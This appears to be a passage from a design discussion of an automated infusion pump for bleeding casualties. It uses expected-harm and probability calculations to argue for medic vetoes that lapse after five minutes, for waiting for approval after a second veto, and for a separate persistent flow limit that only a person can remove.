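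In the fluid example, a veto does more harm than good unless it expires. The window formula assumed that medics never block right proposals, but in the original comparison they blocked 10% of them, and each wrong veto caused 10 units of harm. On average, a medic's answer then prevents 0.4 units of harm by catching errors and causes 0.9 by blocking right proposals. If a veto lasts only five minutes, a wrong one causes 300 seconds of delay, or 0.3 units of harm, and the average harm from blocking falls to about 0.03, so the veto is clearly worth having. Five minutes is a sensible starting point for a bleeding casualty, and the veto should lapse sooner if the pressure drops a further 10.

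When the veto lapses, the pump should announce the increase again and restart the countdown, not act without warning. Its response to another veto should depend on how strongly a veto indicates that the proposal is wrong. Medics in the example cancel 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones, so one veto lowers the chance that the proposal is right from 90% to 53%. That is still above the 33% threshold, which supports asking again and acting on silence. A second veto lowers the chance to 12%, and the pump should then wait for approval. This calculation treats the vetoes as independent, which overstates the evidence in the second, since a medic who has misjudged a casualty once will probably misjudge him again. The pump should still wait, because medics would soon switch off a device that kept counting down after two vetoes.

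Some vetoes should not expire. A medic may refuse the increase because he suspects an internal bleed and wants to keep the pressure low until a surgeon can operate, and that reason will still apply in an hour. The pump could offer two buttons, one that cancels the increase for five minutes and one that sets a maximum flow until a person removes the limit. Pressing the second button by mistake would be risky, so the screen should keep showing the limit, when it was set and who set it.
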